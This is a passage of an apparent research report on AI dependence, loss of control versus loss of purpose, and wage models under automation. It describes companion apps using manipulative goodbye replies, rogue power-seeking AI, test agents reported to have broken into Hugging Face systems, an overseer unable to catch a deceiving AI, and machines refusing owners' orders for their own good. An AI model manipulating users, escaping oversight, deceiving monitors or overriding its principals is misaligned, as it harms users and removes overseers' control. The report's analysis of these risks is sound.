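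The researchers tested the tactics by having 1,161 American adults chat for 15 minutes with a companion built on GPT-4 and then say goodbye. After a neutral reply, people stayed for 16 seconds on average and sent 0.23 messages. When the companion said it wanted to tell them one more thing before they went, they stayed for 98 seconds and sent 3.6 messages. They stayed out of curiosity, not because they expected to enjoy it. In a sample of 250 conversations that continued after a manipulative reply, about three-quarters of the users repeated that they wanted to leave. In a second experiment, the curiosity tactic worked as well after five minutes of conversation as after fifteen.

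A company can lose customers by pressuring them to stay. When De Freitas and colleagues showed the replies to another 1,137 people, the needy and coercive ones made them more inclined to give up the app. Replies that promised one more thing, which had kept people longest, didn't have this effect.

These results show that an app can delay people's departure, but they fall well short of showing that people need it. In the test of real apps, the AI model GPT-4o wrote the users' messages, and the replies came after only four exchanges. The pattern fits a commercial motive, but Chai had the lowest rate of the five even though it carried advertising and sold premium features. A model can also produce clingy replies by imitating clingy characters in fiction, even if no one at the company asked for them.

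### Reliance in real conversations

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of harm in everyday use of an AI assistant. The researchers, some of them at Anthropic, used its Claude models to classify 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations from one week in December 2025. They searched for conversations that could lead users to hold false beliefs, make value judgements that aren't their own, or act in ways that don't fit their values. They call this "situational disempowerment", which is narrower than losing influence over the economy or the state.

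Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, in which the AI might seriously distort a user's view of reality, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Moderate or severe cases of any kind were much more common in conversations about relationships and lifestyle, at roughly 8%. The researchers also rated how much users relied on the AI, from people who function normally without it to people who can't get through the day without it. Some of the most reliant users asked whether to shower or eat first.

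Users gave a thumbs-up more often to conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment than to conversations in general. But approval fell well below average when users had acted on the AI's words and regretted it. A company that trains its models on immediate approval could therefore encourage dependence without intending to. The researchers also used 360 artificial prompts to test a standard preference model, which scores answers during training. It neither strongly favoured disempowering answers nor reliably discouraged them.

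The study examined single conversations with one company's assistant, so it can't show what happened to anyone over time. Someone who says she can't cope without Claude may have been coping badly before she found it, and it may be helping her. Among conversations that users rated, moderate and severe cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, but Sharma and colleagues could not determine why. Changes in who uses the assistant, or in how much they confide in it, might explain some of the rise.

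### The withdrawal test

These cases support a simple test, which compares how well people achieve the same goal after the system is taken away with how well they did before they had it. If they do better, they have learned something from the system. If they do equally well, it was a tool that left their abilities unchanged. If they do worse, it has made them at least partly dependent.

How people manage without a system has to be compared with how they managed before they had it, because a large drop when it disappears may only mean that it was very useful. Pupils with GPT Tutor lost a much larger advantage than those with GPT Base, but they ended up no worse than classes that never had a chatbot. For people who are still learning, the best comparison is with similar people who never had the system. A fifteen-year-old will probably be better at maths than she was at fourteen whatever she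 used, so her improvement could hide the fact that she would have learned more with a textbook.

The result also depends on when the measurement takes place. An endoscopist might miss more adenomas in her first week without AI and recover within a month. A hospital preparing for a power cut needs to know about the first week, while one deciding whether to cancel the software needs to know about the later months. The result also depends on whether people still have what they relied on before. A man who stopped seeing his friends because he preferred a companion app can't simply return to them when the app shuts down.

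Distress alone doesn't count as failing the test. De Freitas and colleagues mention that Replika users reported something like grief when the company removed erotic roleplay from its app. People also grieve when a friend moves away, but that doesn't mean the friendship was bad for them. Replika would fail the test if, after some time, those users were lonelier or less able to form relationships than before they started using it.

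### Calculators and piped water

An adult who has used a calculator for twenty years may be worse at long division than she was at twelve. A town that filled in its wells after laying pipes would be worse off without the pipes than it was before it had them. In both cases people have become dependent, but few of them would want to go back. The withdrawal test detects dependence but doesn't show whether it is harmful.

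Dependence is safer when people can easily replace what they depend on. If a calculator breaks, another will do. Piped water is harder to replace, so a sensible town keeps reserves and people who can repair the system. The supplier's interests also matter. The maker earns nothing extra when people use the calculator more, but a water company with the only pipes in town could charge almost anything, which is a good reason to regulate its prices.

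A lost skill may also have been useful for more than the task the machine took over. Sharma and colleagues don't count it as disempowering when someone who has satellite navigation forgets how to navigate by the stars, because she can still see the world accurately and act on her values. Losing the ability to estimate is more serious, since a person who can't tell roughly what 19 times 21 should be won't notice that she typed an extra zero. An endoscopist likewise needs her own skill to judge whether the growth marked on her screen is real. Bastani and colleagues point out that American aviation regulators advised pilots to use autopilot less so that they could still fly safely when it failed.

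People can safely forget a skill if enough others keep it. A town's residents don't need to know how to purify water as long as its engineers do. If an AI runs the entire waterworks, the engineers may gradually forget too.

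## How loss of purpose differs from loss of control

Writers on AI often discuss loss of control and loss of purpose together, but a remedy for one may do nothing for the other. Consider a town where an AI runs the waterworks and the engineers have forgotten how. The town still owns the building, and the council can still have the AI switched off. But the council has a problem of control if it dares not do so because nobody could keep the water running afterwards. The engineers face a separate problem, loss of purpose, if nothing they do matters any more, to the water or to anything else they care about.

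### What counts as losing control

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence on general-purpose AI, describes loss of control as one or more AI systems operating outside anyone's control, when regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. For this to happen, the systems would need the ability to undermine human control and a tendency to use it, and people would have to deploy them where they had the opportunity. According to the report, AI systems as of February 2026 showed early signs of the relevant abilities, but not at levels that would enable loss of control. Experts disagree about how likely it is. Some find human extinction plausible, while others think that AI will never have the necessary abilities or that monitoring would catch dangerous behaviour in time.

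The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI sets a lower threshold for loss of control. It describes the risk as people losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model", as quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025). By that definition, people have lost control if they can no longer reliably shut a model down, even if no machine has taken over.

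Loss of control can be active or passive. In the active form, AI systems evade or oppose human oversight. In the passive form, people hand over important decisions because they trust the systems or fear falling behind competitors, and then rely on them too heavily to take the decisions back. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) focuses on AI systems that actively seek power, because a system that resists correction is harder to recover from than one that is merely unpredictable. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also includes AI systems gradually gaining economic, cultural and governmental influence.

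The philosopher Joe Carlsmith defines loss of control more narrowly in his essay series *How do we solve the alignment problem?* He calls an AI "rogue" if it seeks power in ways that neither its users nor its designers intended, and he uses the term "loss of control" only when rogue AIs become the dominant actors on the planet. He doesn't apply it to cases where people voluntarily give AIs so much power that the AIs end up running civilisation, though he accepts that this could be bad. He thinks discussions of alignment have too often merged the problem of stopping AIs from seeking power in unintended ways with the problem of making sure that the outcome is good if they have power anyway.

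Suppose the town's council signed the waterworks over to an AI and now can't take them back. The council gave control away by Carlsmith's definition, but lost it by the European one. How the AI came to run the pumps makes little difference to residents who want to know whether the town can still take the waterworks back.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that an organisation may keep legal authority over a system and physical access to it, yet find intervening increasingly hard because it has no workable alternative. The paper's proposed test is whether people can reverse the delegation in practice.

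### One question for each condition

People have lost control when they could not stop or redirect the AI systems even if they chose to, whereas they have lost purpose when nothing they care about would go worse if they made no effort.

The question of purpose covers unpaid effort as well as jobs. The condition of "no effort" is hard to meet, because giving orders, checking results and keeping watch all take effort. Some goals, such as learning to play a sonata, consist partly of the effort itself. Philosophers disagree about whether such goals are enough to give people purpose when nobody else relies on the result.

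Claims about loss of control and loss of purpose both have to specify which people they are about. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, argue that control is always relative to who has it and at what level, so one group may have control of a situation when another has lost it. For example, a town council may be able to redirect a machine-run waterworks while the residents can't. Loss of purpose can be just as uneven, since a machine that replaces the waterworks' engineers may leave the council with more to decide than before.

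Risk surveys sometimes combine loss of purpose with loss of control. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, has one category that covers both delegating key decisions to AI and AI decisions that reduce human control. It lists feeling disempowered, being unable to shape a fulfilling life and losing mental abilities among the possible results. One participant, who worried about people delegating poorly, gave a 10% chance of catastrophe if nothing changes and 5% with pragmatic countermeasures. Readers can't tell how much of either figure, if any, reflects the loss of a fulfilling life.

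### Four combinations

Since each question can have either answer, there are four possible combinations:

| | Something would go worse without people's effort | Nothing would go worse without people's effort |
|---|---|---|
| **People could stop or redirect the systems** | Engineers who use an AI to find leaks | Owners of perfectly obedient machines |
| **People could not** | People whose AI agents have broken loose | Well-kept pets |

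Engineers who use an AI to find leaking pipes keep both control and purpose. They can switch the AI off and search for leaks as they did before, and someone still has to dig up and repair the pipes.

People can also lose control of an AI without losing their purpose. OpenAI reported that in July 2026, AI agents it was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. This fell far short of loss of control as the International AI Safety Report defines it, because OpenAI could still act against the agents once it knew what they had done. But for a time the agents were doing something OpenAI had not intended, and the people who had to deal with it had urgent work that mattered.

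Gorillas are a more lasting example. According to 80,000 Hours' *The flaws that make today's AI architecture unsafe*, a podcast interview about the computer scientist Stuart Russell's book *Human Compatible* (2019), Russell compares people who live alongside more intelligent machines to gorillas, whose habitat and survival depend on human whims. Yet a wild gorilla still has to find food and raise her young, and both would go badly if she stopped trying.

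Suppose every household owns machines that cook, teach, nurse, settle disputes and repair one another. They obey any order, including an order to stop or do something else. If their owner stayed in bed for a year, her children would be just as well educated, her neighbours would be no lonelier and nobody would go hungry. She has kept control of the machines but lost her purpose. Bostrom would call this world deeply redundant because hardly any human effort in it has practical use.

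A well-kept cat has neither control nor purpose. It can't dismiss its owner, who feeds it whether it hunts or sleeps. The owner may still need the cat for company, but it can provide that without trying.

Loss of purpose and loss of control can occur separately, together or not at all, so neither implies the other. One may still make the other more likely.

### When keeping control takes effort

Keeping control of even obedient machines usually takes work. If the machines would drift from their owners' wishes unless somebody checked them, the people who checked them would still have a purpose, because something people care about would go worse without their effort. Everyone can therefore lose their purpose while people keep control only if keeping control takes little or no human work.

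If control does take work, a few people may do all of it. *What Success Might Look Like*, an essay posted on an online forum, describes a fictional woman, Alice, who runs a company whose AI is far more capable than she is. Her job is hard, and if everyone like her neglected it, the system that keeps AIs under human direction would eventually fail. Most people in her world are not needed in this way. The AIs create all the wealth, the average person can't get status or meaning from an economic role, and society has had to invent another source of both, perhaps something like a very advanced online game.

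Chin and colleagues define being in control as being able to set plausibly attainable goals that "are not a foregone conclusion" and reliably achieve them. Nobody controls the sunrise, because the sun will come up whatever anyone does. If the obedient machines learn to predict what their owner wants and provide it before she asks, her goals become as certain as the sunrise. By this definition, she then no longer controls whether she achieves them, although she could still switch off every machine in the house.

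This definition concerns control over one's own affairs, whereas the European definition concerns control over an AI model. Complete loss of purpose is one way to lose the first, broader kind of control. The owner is still better off than the cat, because she can change her situation by turning the machines off.

### From loss of purpose to loss of control

Loss of purpose might lead to loss of control through enfeeblement, in which people lose the ability or the will to run their own affairs because machines do it for them. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) describes people growing physically and mentally weaker once machines do most or all human labour. The paper treats this as a harm in itself and adds that people and institutions whose judgement had weakened might mismanage dangerous technologies left by earlier generations, including AI.

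Hendrycks and colleagues, in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), describe how people could become unneeded without an AI revolt. Companies replace workers with AIs because their rivals would otherwise outcompete them. As society's problems become faster-moving and more complex, people hand over more functions for convenience, and more AI may be the only workable answer to problems that AI has made worse. Once AIs do nearly all the work, people have little incentive to learn anything. They forget how civilisation works and depend completely on the machines, like the humans in the film *WALL-E*.

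Hendrycks and colleagues conclude that in this state humanity "is not flourishing and is no longer in effective control". These two claims need separate support. Lost know-how explains why people would no longer be in control, but not why they wouldn't be flourishing, unless being skilled or being needed is part of a good life.

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) adds a feedback loop. Someone who lets an AI plan her finances and career may lose the ability to recognise bad advice, which leads her to delegate still more. Each decision to delegate can be reasonable on its own. *When Autonomy Breaks* (2025) argues that people could have to choose between making their own decisions, with worse results, and submitting to a machine. That dilemma arises even if people keep all their skills, as long as AI becomes good enough.

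In the 80,000 Hours interview, Russell estimates that people have spent about a trillion person-years learning to be competent, and he thinks they did so because everything would otherwise fall apart. In his view, rewards such as grades and Nobel prizes exist mostly because competence is useful. If competence stops being useful, the culture of learning might decay quickly unless people take steps to preserve it. He counts a future in which the human race "has lost purpose" as a disaster, along with nuclear war and climate change.

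His illustration is E. M. Forster's story *The Machine Stops* (1909), in which a Machine looks after everyone and people pass the time by giving and hearing lectures. Eventually the Machine and the apparatus that mends it both start to break down. Nobody understands the whole Machine well enough to repair it, and when it stops, the people who depend on it die. They lose control of the Machine because for generations people have had no practical reason to learn how it works, not because it rebels.

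Forster's story shows that this sequence is conceivable, but there is little evidence that it would happen. The International AI Safety Report considers the argument that weaker decision-making skills could leave people unable to oversee AI in critical sectors, and that harm to individuals could accumulate across society. It calls these possibilities "highly speculative" and says researchers lack methods to measure such effects. The studies of Turkish pupils and Polish endoscopists found worse performance on particular tasks after short periods of using AI, which supports only the first step of the argument.

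People also keep up some skills that nobody needs. Volunteers still run steam railways, long after diesel and electric trains replaced steam trains. Volunteers might likewise keep a society in control of its machines, but some of the skills that matter, such as sewage treatment, may not attract them. People who have never had to take over from a machine may also overestimate how well they would cope.

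ARCHES recommends tracking attention span, numeracy, literacy, working memory and social skills, so that people would notice a widespread decline. The International AI Safety Report mentions "reliance drills", which organisations can use to find out whether their staff rely on AI too much. These measures could warn of enfeeblement before it led to loss of control, but they wouldn't show whether people had anything worthwhile to do with their skills.

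### Giving orders to a far more capable system

Even people who keep all their skills might have only formal control. In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer asks whether people could give a superintelligent AI sensible instructions, leaving aside whether it would obey them. The AI would probably have options that no human could imagine. Since nobody can give examples of those options, Conitzer writes the memoirs of imaginary humans who serve ants.

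In one memoir, the humans build bridges for the ants and spear anteaters. When a disease kills the colonies, the humans don't know what to do, because they have kept to their tasks and never studied disease. In another, the humans have more freedom and get satisfaction from killing anteaters, so they breed anteaters on farms and release them beside the colonies. The ants can't understand what a farm is. If the humans may act only in ways that ants would recognise, they can lead an infected ant away from its colony but can't develop an antifungal drug.

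The last memoir describes a council of humans who try to work out what the ants would want if they understood what humans understand. The council has engineers build spaceships to carry ants at close to the speed of light. The council's question may not have an answer, since an ant that could understand space travel would be a very different creature. Across the memoirs, the humans either waste most of their abilities or make the important decisions themselves.

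*What Success Might Look Like* takes the opposite view, arguing that Alice can still direct her company's research by discussing it at the right level, even though she can't follow it. Her assistant Bob, a copy of the company's AI, prepares models and demonstrations that show how the research will affect things she understands, and she makes the key decisions. The essay compares her to a consumer who can't make a product but can often tell when it doesn't work.

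The ants could use this method up to a point. If their colonies were dying, they would notice and could demand that it stop, without knowing what a drug is, but they would miss an anteater farm beyond the horizon. Alice faces the same problem, and the essay's solution is to have AIs from another company check Bob's work. A human officer called Charlie also questions Bob, but the essay concedes that Charlie couldn't catch an AI that intended to deceive him. Alice's control therefore depends on most of the AIs being honest, and even then she can judge only the effects she can recognise.

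How serious this is depends on how much people could learn to understand. Conitzer accepts that he would worry less if AI were only somewhat beyond human reach, for example if it understood every subject as well as a very talented person could understand one after a lifetime of study. He doubts that progress would stop there, partly because humans appeared so recently. He also suggests that quantum physics may already be near the limit of what people can grasp, since they still lack a good intuitive understanding of it after a century. But engineers have used quantum physics to build lasers, so people can sometimes direct work that they can't picture. They can also ask Bob to explain something another way, which ants can't do. The comparison with ants may therefore exaggerate the gap, though even a smaller gap could leave a great deal that people don't understand.

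The dispute affects purpose as well as control. If Alice's decisions improve the results, she has both. If they make no difference, or if the AIs would do slightly better without her, her hard work isn't needed and her authority is mostly ceremonial.

### What success at safety leaves open

Most work on alignment and shutdown addresses control. Alignment aims to make AI systems act as people intend, and a working off switch lets people stop a system that doesn't. In Carlsmith's account, solving alignment requires people to build superintelligent AI agents, avoid losing control, gain access to the main benefits of superintelligence and become able to draw safely on the agents' main useful abilities. He uses "victory" to mean avoiding loss of control and gaining access to the benefits. Owners of obedient superintelligent machines would have met all these requirements but would have nothing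 left to do.

Carlsmith expects advanced AI to make human abilities radically uncompetitive even if no system goes rogue, and he doesn't claim that solving alignment would be enough for a good future. People might be tempted to defer to AIs about more and more, until they "retire" from acting in the world and have things done for them. He hopes that at least some people will instead keep trying to understand their situation and shape it, with AIs as their assistants. Solving alignment could make that harder to sustain, because the more trustworthy and useful the assistants are, the less reason people have to do things without them.

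Russell thinks well-designed machines could help with purpose too. He proposes AI systems that aim only to satisfy human preferences, start out uncertain about what those are and learn about them from human behaviour. He argues that, in the long run, people don't want to become feeble, so such a machine would sometimes refuse to help, just as parents eventually stop tying a child's shoelaces.

Keeping people skilled conflicts with keeping them in control when a machine refuses an order for its owner's own good, much as a parent might refuse a child. If the owner can overrule the machine, she keeps control but may choose the easy option every morning and lose her skills. Making the refusal final would preserve her skills but take away some of her control. Children grow up and stop needing their parents' permission, but people might never catch up with the machine.

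People could avoid some of this conflict by deciding in advance which tasks to keep for themselves. For example, the town could vote to have its engineers run the waterworks without AI for one week every year. That would help them remain able to take over, but it would leave them with little to do for the other fifty-one weeks.

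## Whether human work can lose its economic value

An engineer who is no longer needed at the waterworks will look for another job. Her work has lost its economic value only if nobody will pay her enough to live on, because machines do everything she can do at a lower cost. This condition, economic obsolescence, requires much more than losing a job, and economists disagree about whether it could ever apply to most people.

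### Jobs as bundles of tasks

Economists who study automation usually treat a job as a bundle of tasks, because a machine seldom takes over a whole job at once. Korinek and Suh (2024) use their own profession as an example in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*. Economists teach, and teaching consists of much smaller tasks, such as recalling theories, preparing slides, answering questions and marking. A computer may be able to do some of these long before the others.

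Automating a task takes that work away from people, but it also makes the final product cheaper. If customers respond by buying more, employers need more people for the tasks that machines still can't do. Suppose an engineer spends eight hours on each pipe inspection, six studying sensor readings and two on site. If an AI reads the sensors at almost no cost, each inspection takes only two hours of human work. A town that keeps ordering ten inspections a month then needs 20 hours of an engineer's time instead of 80. If the lower price leads it to order forty, it needs 80 hours again, and if it orders more than forty, it needs more hours than before.

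Demand doesn't always grow like this. Tawil (2026), in *The AI Labor Debate*, describes a shop where four self-service checkouts and one attendant replace four cashiers. Output per worker rises, but shoppers don't buy four times as many groceries, so employment falls. Wages and employment among hand-weavers also fell sharply in the early nineteenth century, after the mechanised loom spread.

New occupations have also created work. According to Tawil, 60% of American jobs in 2018 were in professions that did not exist in 1940. Korinek and Suh argue that new occupations merely recombine old elementary tasks. Writing prompts for an AI was a new job, but it consisted of deciding what one wants, writing it down, reading the result and judging it, all of which people already did. If Korinek and Suh are right, machines that could do every elementary task could also do any new job as soon as it appeared.

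### Comparative advantage and the wage cap

Even if machines became better than people at every task, employers might still hire people. The principle of comparative advantage, which the economist David Ricardo used to explain trade between countries, explains why.

Imagine the town rents a machine for eight hours a day. In an hour, the machine can write 100 maintenance reports or answer 10 calls from residents, while a person can write 1 report or answer 5 calls, so the machine is better at both. Residents make 40 calls a day, and the town wants as many reports as it can get.

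| | Calls answered | Reports written |
|---|---|---|
| Machine works alone | 40 | 400 |
| Person writes reports for eight hours | 40 | 408 |
| Person answers calls for eight hours | 40 | 800 |

When the person answers the calls, the machine has four more hours, in which it writes another 400 reports. She has a comparative advantage in calls because she could write only a fifth of a report in the time she takes to answer one, whereas the machine could write ten in the time it takes.

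The same arithmetic limits her pay. An hour of her work saves half an hour of the machine's time. If machine time costs $40 an hour, the town won't pay her more than $20, because above that it could rent extra machine time more cheaply:

highest hourly wage = (her calls per hour ÷ the machine's calls per hour) × price of a machine-hour = (5 ÷ 10) × $40 = $20

If the price of machine time falls a hundredfold, to 40 cents an hour, the town will pay her at most 20 cents an hour, or $1.60 for a full day. She is as good at her job as before and still has a comparative advantage in answering calls. The same would happen if the machine became a hundred times faster at both tasks for the same price.

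Comparative advantage guarantees that people have something to trade, but not that they can live on what they earn. If a worker's pay fell from $20 to 20 cents, she could buy as much as before if food and rent also fell a hundredfold. But growing food and housing people take land and energy, which data centres also use, so these prices may fall much less. A minimum wage wouldn't help her either, because her employer would then rent a machine instead.

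Optimists sometimes reply that computing power will always have better uses than answering calls, which would keep its price up. If demand for computing grows as fast as the supply, machine time will still cost $40 and she can still earn $20. Her pay therefore depends on the price of computing as well as on the machines' abilities.

### The comparison with horses

In the 1980s the economist Wassily Leontief compared human workers to horses. Horses kept a comparative advantage after tractors and lorries arrived, since there was always something they were least bad at. But once most horses' work was worth less than the cost of their feed and stabling, their owners stopped breeding them.

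Benzell and Fradkin, in *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?*, discuss a related comparison in which people are to AI as ants are to people. Some argue that even a vastly superior AI would trade with us, because its time has other uses. But what happened to horses suggests that such trade may be worthwhile only at a price too low to keep the weaker party alive.

The usual reply is that people are much more adaptable than horses, which could do little except pull and carry. When machines took over farm work, people moved to factories and then to offices. This explains why earlier machines didn't make people obsolete, but adaptability wouldn't protect people's jobs from a machine that can do every job they might move to.

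Unlike horses, people can also own things, so a person with shares in AI companies, or a pension paid from taxes on those companies, can live without wages. This reply is stronger, but anyone who makes it concedes that work could lose its value and relies on people having another income. Whether they could keep that income once nobody needed their work is a political question.

### Restrepo's economy after AGI

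Restrepo (2025) generalizes the wage cap in *We Won't be Missed*. He assumes that computers with enough computing power can eventually do any work, including physical work through machines they control, and that the supply of computing power grows without limit.

He divides work into bottleneck work and supplementary work. Output can't keep rising unless the economy does more bottleneck work or the price of that work becomes exorbitant. Producing energy, feeding people and advancing science are probably examples. Growth can continue without any increase in supplementary work, which might include the arts, hospitality, customer support and, he suspects, academic economics. As computing power expands, the economy automates all bottleneck work, because a fixed number of people would otherwise limit growth. It may leave some supplementary work entirely to people.

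This seems to contradict Ricardo's principle of comparative advantage, which might suggest that people and machines will specialise in different things. Restrepo replies that people after AGI are like a small country trading with a very large one. In such cases the large country often makes both goods, and its costs set their relative price.

If all work is bottleneck work, output in the long run is

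Y = A × (Q + H)

where Q is the economy's computing power, H is the computing power that machines would need to replicate everybody's work, and A is the output from each unit of computing. The plus sign matters most. In today's economy, better machines usually make workers more productive, but in this equation a new data centre adds its own output and leaves the value of human work where it was. A worker earns A times the computing needed to replicate her most demanding task. People who do supplementary work that machines leave alone earn even less than it would cost to replicate them, or firms would have automated that work too. Wages therefore stop growing while output continues to grow with Q, and labour's share of income, which can be no more than H ÷ (Q + H), shrinks towards zero.

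Labour's share could take a long time to fall. Restrepo cites estimates of at least 10^16 operations per second for a human brain and about 10^21 for all the computers in the economy. Eight billion brains would total roughly 10^26, so by this measure labour's share could still be close to 100%. It could stay above half until computing power had grown about 80,000-fold. If machines can replicate a person's work with far less computing than a brain uses, the 10^26 figure is too high and the fall comes sooner. Restrepo thinks the economy's computing power might reach 10^54 operations per second in the very long run, which would make labour's share negligible.

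Restrepo also proves that total wages after AGI would be at least as high as in an economy without it. He argues that workers could always set up a zone without AGI and produce what they did before, so in an efficient market they can't earn less than they would there. But his baseline is an economy with no computing power at all, not the economy just before AGI arrives, so wages could rise above that baseline and then fall. The result also covers only total wages, so some workers could lose heavily. It fails if production needs another scarce input, such as land, because the zone would have to compete with the AGI economy for it. Restrepo expects this problem to be limited, since AGI would help expand the supply of land and energy.

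Workers experience automation differently depending on what limits it. If computing power is scarce, firms automate gradually, and people move to other tasks as their pay declines. If computing power is plentiful but firms are waiting for better algorithms, people with skills that programs can't yet replace may earn very high wages until a new program takes over the last task only they could do, and then their pay drops suddenly.

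In Restrepo's model, people become nearly unneeded for economic growth but not necessarily obsolete, since they may still earn a reasonable wage. He writes that today, "if half of us stopped working, the economy would collapse", whereas after AGI it would make little difference to output.

*Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) shows how much depends on automating everything. Suppose machines can never do one essential kind of physical work, and that output combines cognitive work C and physical work P as

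Y = A × C^(1−β) × P^β

Labour's share of income then settles at β. If β is 0.3, workers receive 30% of a growing output, so their wages grow too. This doesn't refute Restrepo, since it depends on rejecting his premise that machines will eventually do all work. The paper's title refers to the roboticist Hans Moravec's observation that some things people find easy, such as seeing, take a great deal of computation. That is a reason to expect physical work to take longer to automate, but not to expect that it never will be automated. Marinescu, in *Comments on Betsey Stevenson's article*, makes the more modest claim that machines won't do in-person work cost-effectively in the medium run. She expects AI to push people from intellectual into physical jobs, often after a long spell of unemployment.

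### When wages rise and when they collapse

Restrepo mostly describes where the economy ends up, while Korinek and Suh examine how it gets there. They rank tasks by how much computing each requires and assume that automation advances from the least demanding tasks to the more demanding ones. In their model, wages depend on how fast automation advances compared with how fast capital accumulates, where capital means the machines, computers and factories that can do automated tasks.

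At first automation raises wages, because machines do the easy tasks cheaply and people concentrate on the rest, where their work is scarce. Later, too few tasks remain for the number of workers, and labour stops being scarce. This happens once the automated share of tasks reaches K ÷ (K + L), where K is the amount of capital and L the amount of labour. The threshold is half of all tasks if the two are equal, and about 91% if there is ten times as much capital as labour. Beyond that point an extra worker is worth no more than an extra machine, even though some tasks still require a person. In one example with abundant capital, wages climb steeply until machines can do about 80% of tasks, and soon afterwards fall by about 85%.

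Korinek and Suh also simulated four scenarios:

| Scenario | How automation proceeds | What happens to wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | Machines take over 1% of the remaining tasks each year, without end | They rise roughly in line with output, at about 2% a year |
| Baseline AGI | Machines can do everything after 20 years | They rise slightly, then collapse before automation is complete |
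| Aggressive AGI | Machines can do everything after 5 years | They collapse after about three years |
| Bout of automation | Machines take over many tasks quickly, but a long tail remains | They collapse, then start to recover around year nine |

They use "collapse" to mean that a worker comes to earn only as much as a unit of capital. Their parameter values imply a wage that starts at about 1.4 units of output and falls to 0.5, a loss of nearly two-thirds. Workers in their model would also earn 0.5 if machines could do nothing. The collapse is therefore compatible with Restrepo's guarantee. Workers lose everything that automation had added to their wages, but they end up no worse off than in an economy without machines.

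A two-thirds fall in wages might not make most people economically obsolete. According to *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024), average returns to labour grew to about 20 times subsistence during the industrial age, because labour was the scarce factor. If so, the average worker could lose two-thirds of her wage and still have enough to survive, but many low earners could not.

Two extensions of Korinek and Suh's model have opposite effects on wages. If a resource in fixed supply, such as minerals, accounts for 10% of output, wages peak after about ten years even under business as usual and later fall to the return on capital. If machines also automate research, faster technical progress can raise wages again after a collapse. Korinek and Suh consider both effects plausible but don't combine them in one model, so their work doesn't show which would be stronger.

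### Work that people want a person to do

The wage cap assumes that customers care only about the result. Restrepo defends this assumption even for therapy and medicine. He imagines an AI therapist that knows its patient perfectly, never tires and is available at any hour, and asks whether anyone would still insist on a human. He also doubts that parents would deny a sick child the best treatment just because a machine provided it.

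His examples are persuasive because a patient mainly wants to get better. Chess fans, however, want to see what a person can do. They still watch human tournaments, decades after computers began beating the best players, and a stronger program is no substitute, however cheap. People may also have moral reasons to reserve a task for humans. Someone might think that only a human should sentence another human to prison, even if a machine would be more consistent. By this report's definition, people are still needed in such cases because the goal includes a person doing the work.

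Korinek and Suh call jobs that society keeps for people "nostalgic", and suggest priests, judges and lawmakers as examples. With enough of these jobs, labour could stay scarce and wages could keep rising even if machines could do everything. But Korinek and Suh doubt that all of these jobs would last. If AI judges proved much fairer than human ones, it would be hard to justify leaving cases to people who make more mistakes. Robots might also become so lifelike that customers couldn't tell whether they were dealing with a person. A government could protect wages by slowing automation more generally, but in their simulation this eventually loses almost all the output the economy could have produced.

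It is also unclear how many people such work could support. Tawil quotes the economist Daniel Susskind's warning that "there might not be enough demand to provide employment for everyone who wants it". A few chess players can entertain millions of spectators, so chess will never employ many people. Care and teaching could employ more because they take many hours per person served, but only if customers still prefer humans and can afford to pay them.

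### Young workers in the 2026 payroll data

AI can already do many professional tasks in isolation. Tawil describes a test on 220 tasks in which expert judges rated the work of GPT-5.4, which OpenAI released in March 2026, as at least equal to a human professional's 83% of the time. Yet employment has changed much less than this result might suggest.

The most detailed American evidence comes from Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen's *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (revised August 2026). They used records from the payroll company ADP to follow the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026, covering 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers each month. They sorted occupations into five groups by how susceptible their tasks are to automation by language models, and measured changes in employment since November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT.

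They found no sign of widespread job losses. Employment in the sample grew by about 6% overall and by about 4% in the most exposed fifth of occupations. But between 2022 and 2026, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths, while it rose by about 10% in the other three. This left young workers' employment in the exposed occupations 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the rest, compared with a shortfall of 15% in July 2025. Employment of workers aged 35 to 49 grew by about 10% even in the exposed occupations.

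The gap opened because employers hired fewer young people, not because they dismissed more. It was concentrated in occupations where people mostly use Anthropic's Claude to do tasks for them. Occupations where people mostly use it to assist their own work showed no similar pattern. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI replaces textbook knowledge more easily than the practical knowledge that comes with experience, which would explain why older workers have been safer.

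Young workers' employment in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI fell by about 18 percentage points relative to the least exposed fifth, but the researchers stress that this doesn't prove AI caused the gap. When they account for the share of college graduates in each occupation, the gap halves to about 9 points and is only weakly significant. Education might explain the gap, or AI might be affecting graduates' jobs in particular. The two sets of occupations had also diverged at times before ChatGPT, especially during the pandemic, and the gap is smaller in national surveys than in ADP's data.

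In OPB's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026), the economist David Deming suspects remote work is behind the fall in junior hiring, and he points out that the fall seems to have started about six months before ChatGPT appeared. Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested the remote-work explanation and found that accounting for it reduced the 18-point difference only to about 15. That weakens Deming's explanation but doesn't answer his point about timing.

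Another objection, from the Economic Policy Institute's series *Class of 2026*, is that a generally weak labour market may explain much of young workers' trouble. Unemployment has also risen among young people without degrees, who are much less likely to work in occupations exposed to AI. But a general slump would not by itself explain why young workers' employment fell in exposed occupations and grew in others. AI has probably made some entry-level jobs harder to get, though how many is uncertain.

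When researchers count workers by occupation, a graduate who never finds a programming job doesn't appear among the programmers. *Graduating Into Disruption* (Orr, Tucker and Warren, 2026) avoids this problem by measuring exposure by college major, based on the jobs that graduates in each subject took before generative AI spread.

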